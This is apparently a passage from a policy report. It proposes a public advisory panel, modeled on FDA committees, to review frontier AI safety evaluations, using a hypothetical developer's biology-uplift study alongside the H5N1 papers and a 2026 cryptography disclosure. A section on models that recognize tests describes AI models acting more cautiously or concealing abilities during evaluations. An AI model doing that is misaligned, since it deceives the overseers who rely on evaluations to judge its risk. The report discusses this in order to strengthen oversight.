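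A worse result would also be harder to publish. If the model had raised scores by 40 points, malicious people could learn from the public version which model to try. The panel could reasonably hold back the figure until Cedar had strengthened its safeguards, much as security researchers often wait for a software company to fix a flaw before describing it publicly.

### Why hazards differ from trade secrets

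The FDA's redaction rules mainly protect trade secrets, and disclosing a trade secret harms its owner. The owner can therefore choose to accept the loss, as a sponsor does when it submits a document with no redactions. The harm from an information hazard falls on other people who have not agreed to it, so Cedar can't accept the risk of an epidemic on their behalf.

A developer's own judgment should also carry less weight on hazards. Cedar knows better than anyone how a competitor could use its training methods, but it may know less than a virologist about which passages would help an attacker. It could also publish too much to show off the model's knowledge of biology, or too little, using public safety as an excuse to hide a weak study.

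The panel should have separate tests for withholding business information and hazardous information. For business information, the developer would have to show probable competitive harm, as a drug sponsor does. For hazardous information, specialists without ties to the developer would judge how much a passage adds to what an attacker could already find. They should lean toward withholding it, because nobody can recall a published method for making a virus, whereas a court can compensate the owner of a stolen trade secret.

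FOIA does not draw this distinction clearly. It exempts classified information, but most of a company's test results are not classified. Officials could often withhold a hazardous passage as confidential commercial information, but that ground would be much weaker if the company was willing to release the passage. A law creating the panel should include an explicit exemption for hazards, with an outside check on how officials use it.

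### The closed review of the bird flu papers

A US advisory board faced a similar problem in 2011. Two research teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had altered H5N1 bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one team at the University of Wisconsin, and Ron Fouchier led the other at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands. The journals *Nature* and *Science* planned to publish the results.

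In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended leaving key details out of the H5N1 papers because someone could use them to create and release a dangerous virus. The advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and the journals held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center. The journals accepted redaction in principle, provided the government developed a way to share the details with people who needed them (Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*).

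The board met again in closed session on March 29 and 30, 2012. By then, the researchers had revised their papers and presented non-public data at an earlier meeting (NSABB, 2012). The members considered evidence including unpublished data on the spread of the disease, the views of influenza experts and security information (NIH, 2012). They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some further clarifications. Both papers appeared within a few months.

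The board's closed review is a useful precedent for an AI panel because members could weigh evidence too sensitive for an open meeting, and the public still learned the votes and the main reasons. The board is subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), so the law already allows closed reviews of hazardous research.

But outsiders could not tell whether the secret evidence justified the change in advice. Michael Osterholm, a board member who ran the Minnesota center, complained that the review was biased. He called the classified briefing that had influenced many members "incomplete and, dare I say, useless," according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Osterholm was a dissenter, and other members may have found the briefing more helpful. But if his complaint had stayed private, readers would have had no reason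 to doubt the official statement.

The government had also ruled out the board's preferred option. In December, members had wanted the journals to publish only brief announcements and vetted experts to receive the full data and methods. Before the March meeting, officials concluded that this would be too hard to organize, so members had to choose between full publication and none. Osterholm thought this only postponed the problem.

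Cedar's package would fail in the same way if members had no secure system for reading the restricted material. The organizers should set up that system, and decide who can use it, before they have a dangerous result to discuss.

### The cryptography statement

In December 2026, two AI developers had to decide how much to disclose about a hazard that their own models had found. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

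The companies disclosed that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that they would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. But they did not disclose the names of the affected algorithms, their methods, or the exact timelines of the discoveries. They had consulted the US government closely "on what to disclose and when."

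The case for secrecy was strong because an attacker who knew the method could use it against systems that had not yet switched, and most organizations could follow the advice to switch without knowing how the attack worked.

Still, the partial disclosure caused confusion. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets.

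A small panel of cryptographers with security clearances could have examined the findings and published one agreed assessment of their severity. It would have needed to meet within days, and each new member would have made a leak more likely. But the panel could have explained how officials and the companies decided what to withhold, which the joint statement did not do.

Anthropic was much more open in July about two other attacks its model had helped find. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing the details carried much less risk.

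Reviewers can sometimes check an attack without learning how it works. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack is easy to verify, because anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures on messages they choose. A panel could test the forgeries without the code by choosing the messages and asking the company to return only the forged signatures. The AES result is harder to verify because it is a subtle increase in speed rather than a full break. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts must still confirm that the theorem states the intended claim.

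There is no equally safe demonstration in biology. A panel cannot ask Cedar to make the virus to prove that a plan works, so it would have to rely more on judgment and indirect tests.

### Members who depend on the developers

A panel needs members who understand frontier models, but many of those people have worked for a developer or hope to, and some own shares in one. OpenAI and Anthropic are aiming for stock market debuts that could set records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), so a former employee's shares could be worth far more than the sums involved in most FDA conflict-of-interest cases.

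Panel members may depend on AI companies for more than money. An academic may need early access to a model for research, and an evaluator may need the company's permission to do any work at all. The AI Now Institute notes that evaluators will also probably need cloud computing, and that its main US providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell AI products themselves. This conflict has no obvious counterpart at the FDA. Panel members should therefore disclose free access, computing credits and job negotiations as well as investments and fees.

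Excluding everyone with a tie would probably leave too few experts on how models work. But many questions in a package do not require that expertise. A statistician could have spotted the problem with Cedar's sample, and a virologist could judge the scoring guide. The panel could reserve most votes for experts in such fields and let specialists from the AI industry present evidence without voting. Evidence from FDA committees suggests that the panel should be strictest with people who have ties only to the company under review.

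A legal right of access would help more than any form. If developers had to give approved evaluators access to their models, an expert could criticize a developer without risking the ability to work.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants mandatory industry fees to pay for the regulator and outside evaluators, but AI Now warns that the FDA's fees have given drug companies leverage, because the agency negotiates with them over how to use the money and reports back to them. A levy set by law, without such negotiations, would still raise the money but remove most of that leverage.

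### Questions without agreed thresholds

The FDA usually agrees with a sponsor on a trial's main outcome before the trial begins, and approval depends on a legal standard of effectiveness. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds and decide when a model has crossed them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

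Without an agreed threshold, the wording of a voting question matters even more than it does at the FDA. If the organizers ask Cedar's panel, "Does the study show that the model gives dangerous help?" every member could vote no, because the estimated improvement is only 8 points. If they ask, "Does the study rule out dangerous help?" they could all vote no again, because the interval extends to 17. A company could then advertise the first result while a critic quotes the second.

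The second question is better for a release decision because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it still assumes that 15 points is the right threshold. Members might think even 5 points would be unacceptable for a model with a hundred million users, or that a written plan is weak evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory.

Sceptics are right that a vote can make an arbitrary threshold look scientific. The AI Now Institute also notes that makers of general-purpose models seldom make specific, testable claims. The Ada Lovelace Institute would start with lighter approval requirements and more transparency, and impose standard thresholds only after regulators have agreed on tests.

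A panel could help produce those standards. It could meet once to debate the test and the threshold before anyone knew the results, and again to consider whether the model had passed. The first meeting would involve fewer secrets, and developers could use its conclusions for several models. It would also prevent arguments like the one over deramiocel's analysis plan.

Until thresholds are firmer, panel members' explanations will be more useful than the vote count. A seven-to-five vote on Cedar's model could reflect a dispute over the sample, the threshold or the filter, and each dispute would call for a different response.

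### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a pill in a clinical trial, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic's risk report acknowledges that a model could recognize an evaluation, and one that did might act more cautiously than it would elsewhere or conceal an ability.

Cars are a closer comparison than drugs. Volkswagen installed software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the scandal as a reason not to rely on one-off checks. Volkswagen's engineers designed the deception, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

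Even a strong panel could not solve the problem that models may behave differently when they recognize a test just by reading documents. But it could require each package to report how often the model showed signs of recognizing a test and whether its behavior changed when it did. Reviewers could also compare the test results with records of ordinary use, with personal information removed. If the two differed a lot, members should give the tests little weight.

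If Cedar's model gives a participant dangerous help, that is good evidence that it can do so, whether or not it recognized the test. Poor performance is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have held back. A panel should therefore be more skeptical of reassuring results than of alarming ones, and the voting question should specify whether the claim is that the model can give dangerous help or that it can't.

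### Fitting a review between releases

A panel that copied the FDA's eleven-week timetable would often discuss a product that was already out of date. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report had the same problem.

Much of the FDA's schedule allows time for writing a document from scratch and arguing over redactions. A standing AI panel could work faster if its members already had security clearances and had disclosed their interests. The hypothetical timetable below is for Cedar's model.

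| Business day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cedar submits its document and gives reviewers access to the model |
| 11 | Reviewers finish testing, and officials rule on redactions |
| 16 | Members receive both full documents |
| 21 | The public receives the public version |
| 26 | The panel meets and votes |
| 31 | Cedar publishes its reply |

This would take just over six weeks and give the public five business days to read the package, more than the FDA's minimum of two. The ten days for testing match what METR had for Claude Opus 5.5. Evaluators could also start before the model was finished. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests testing during training as well as after it.

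Six weeks is still a long time in a competitive market, and developers could fairly complain if every small update had to wait. The panel should see only models that bring a new kind of risk or a large increase in ability, as the FDA sends only some drugs to a committee. The FDA can also approve planned changes to medical software in advance, so the company doesn't need a new approval for each one. An AI developer could get similar treatment for updates that stay within limits the panel has already discussed.

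That approach has a known weakness. The FDA clears some devices because they resemble earlier ones, and the Ada Lovelace Institute describes how successive generations can drift a long way from the product the agency originally approved. Cedar should therefore have to compare each update with the last model the panel reviewed, not just with the previous update.

A staged release would reduce the downside of waiting for the panel. OpenAI plans to offer Astra widely while limiting its riskiest abilities to trusted testers. Cedar could do the same with biology abilities until the panel had met.

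### Who would have to answer the panel

An FDA committee advises an agency that must approve or reject the product. For most frontier models, the company makes the equivalent decision itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's policy, under which its senior leaders review the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision." The paper gave Amazon 10% for having designated people who could advise and challenge management on risk.

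A panel could advise the company directly. Before a meeting, Cedar could promise not to release the model until it had published a reply to the panel's main reasons, including those of the minority, though it would remain free to disagree. Like Amylyx's promise about Relyvrio, this public promise might influence what the company did later.

The AI Now Institute would probably consider this too weak. It argues that the FDA gets most of its power from controlling market access, and that companies have the strongest reason to cooperate before approval. Doctors and insurers add pressure by refusing to prescribe or pay for a drug. Business customers and insurers could respond similarly to a panel's vote on an AI model, but there is little evidence yet that they would.

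A voluntary panel would also hear mainly from developers that expected to do well. Congress could reduce this problem by adapting the FDA's refer-or-explain rule to require a developer to take its most capable new models to the panel or publish its reasons for not doing so. At the FDA, the explanation can shrink to a sentence, so the law should set criteria for skipping a meeting and let someone other than the developer apply them.

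If models needed a regulator's approval before release, the regulator would have to respond to the panel instead. This would make the panel's advice matter more but also bring back the costs and delays that critics of licensing fear. Starting with a voluntary panel makes sense because it would test the meetings and documents before they had legal force.

### What a pilot should measure

A pilot could begin with a model already on sale, so that no release depends on the outcome, and then cover two or three new ones. Some confidential audits should run alongside it for comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a good case that many details should stay secret and need experts to interpret them. The pilot should therefore test what a public meeting adds to a report by people who have seen those details.

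One way to judge the pilot is by how much new information it reveals. Before each meeting, an independent reader would list the main safety claims in the developer's system card. Afterward, the reader would count the important facts, errors and disagreements that came out only in the briefing package or the discussion. The organizers should not do this themselves, because they would want the pilot to look useful.

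To assess the danger of publishing, specialists who had not seen the restricted material would read a draft of the public version and try to extract anything that could help an attacker. If they kept finding serious leaks after officials had finished their redactions, the panel should stop publishing until it had a better process.

The pilot should also record how many days the review delayed a release, how many qualified candidates the conflict rules excluded, and whether the developer changed a test, a safeguard or a release date in response. A changed plan would not prove that the panel was right, so members could also make predictions for researchers to check later, such as a 30% chance that outsiders will get around Cedar's filter within six months. A few meetings would not be nearly enough to show whether panels prevent disasters.

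The most informative test would be to have members vote twice, first after reading only the public version and again after seeing the restricted material. If few votes changed, outsiders could be fairly confident that the public version was a good guide to the evidence. If many changed, the open debate would be misleading, and a confidential audit might serve the public better.
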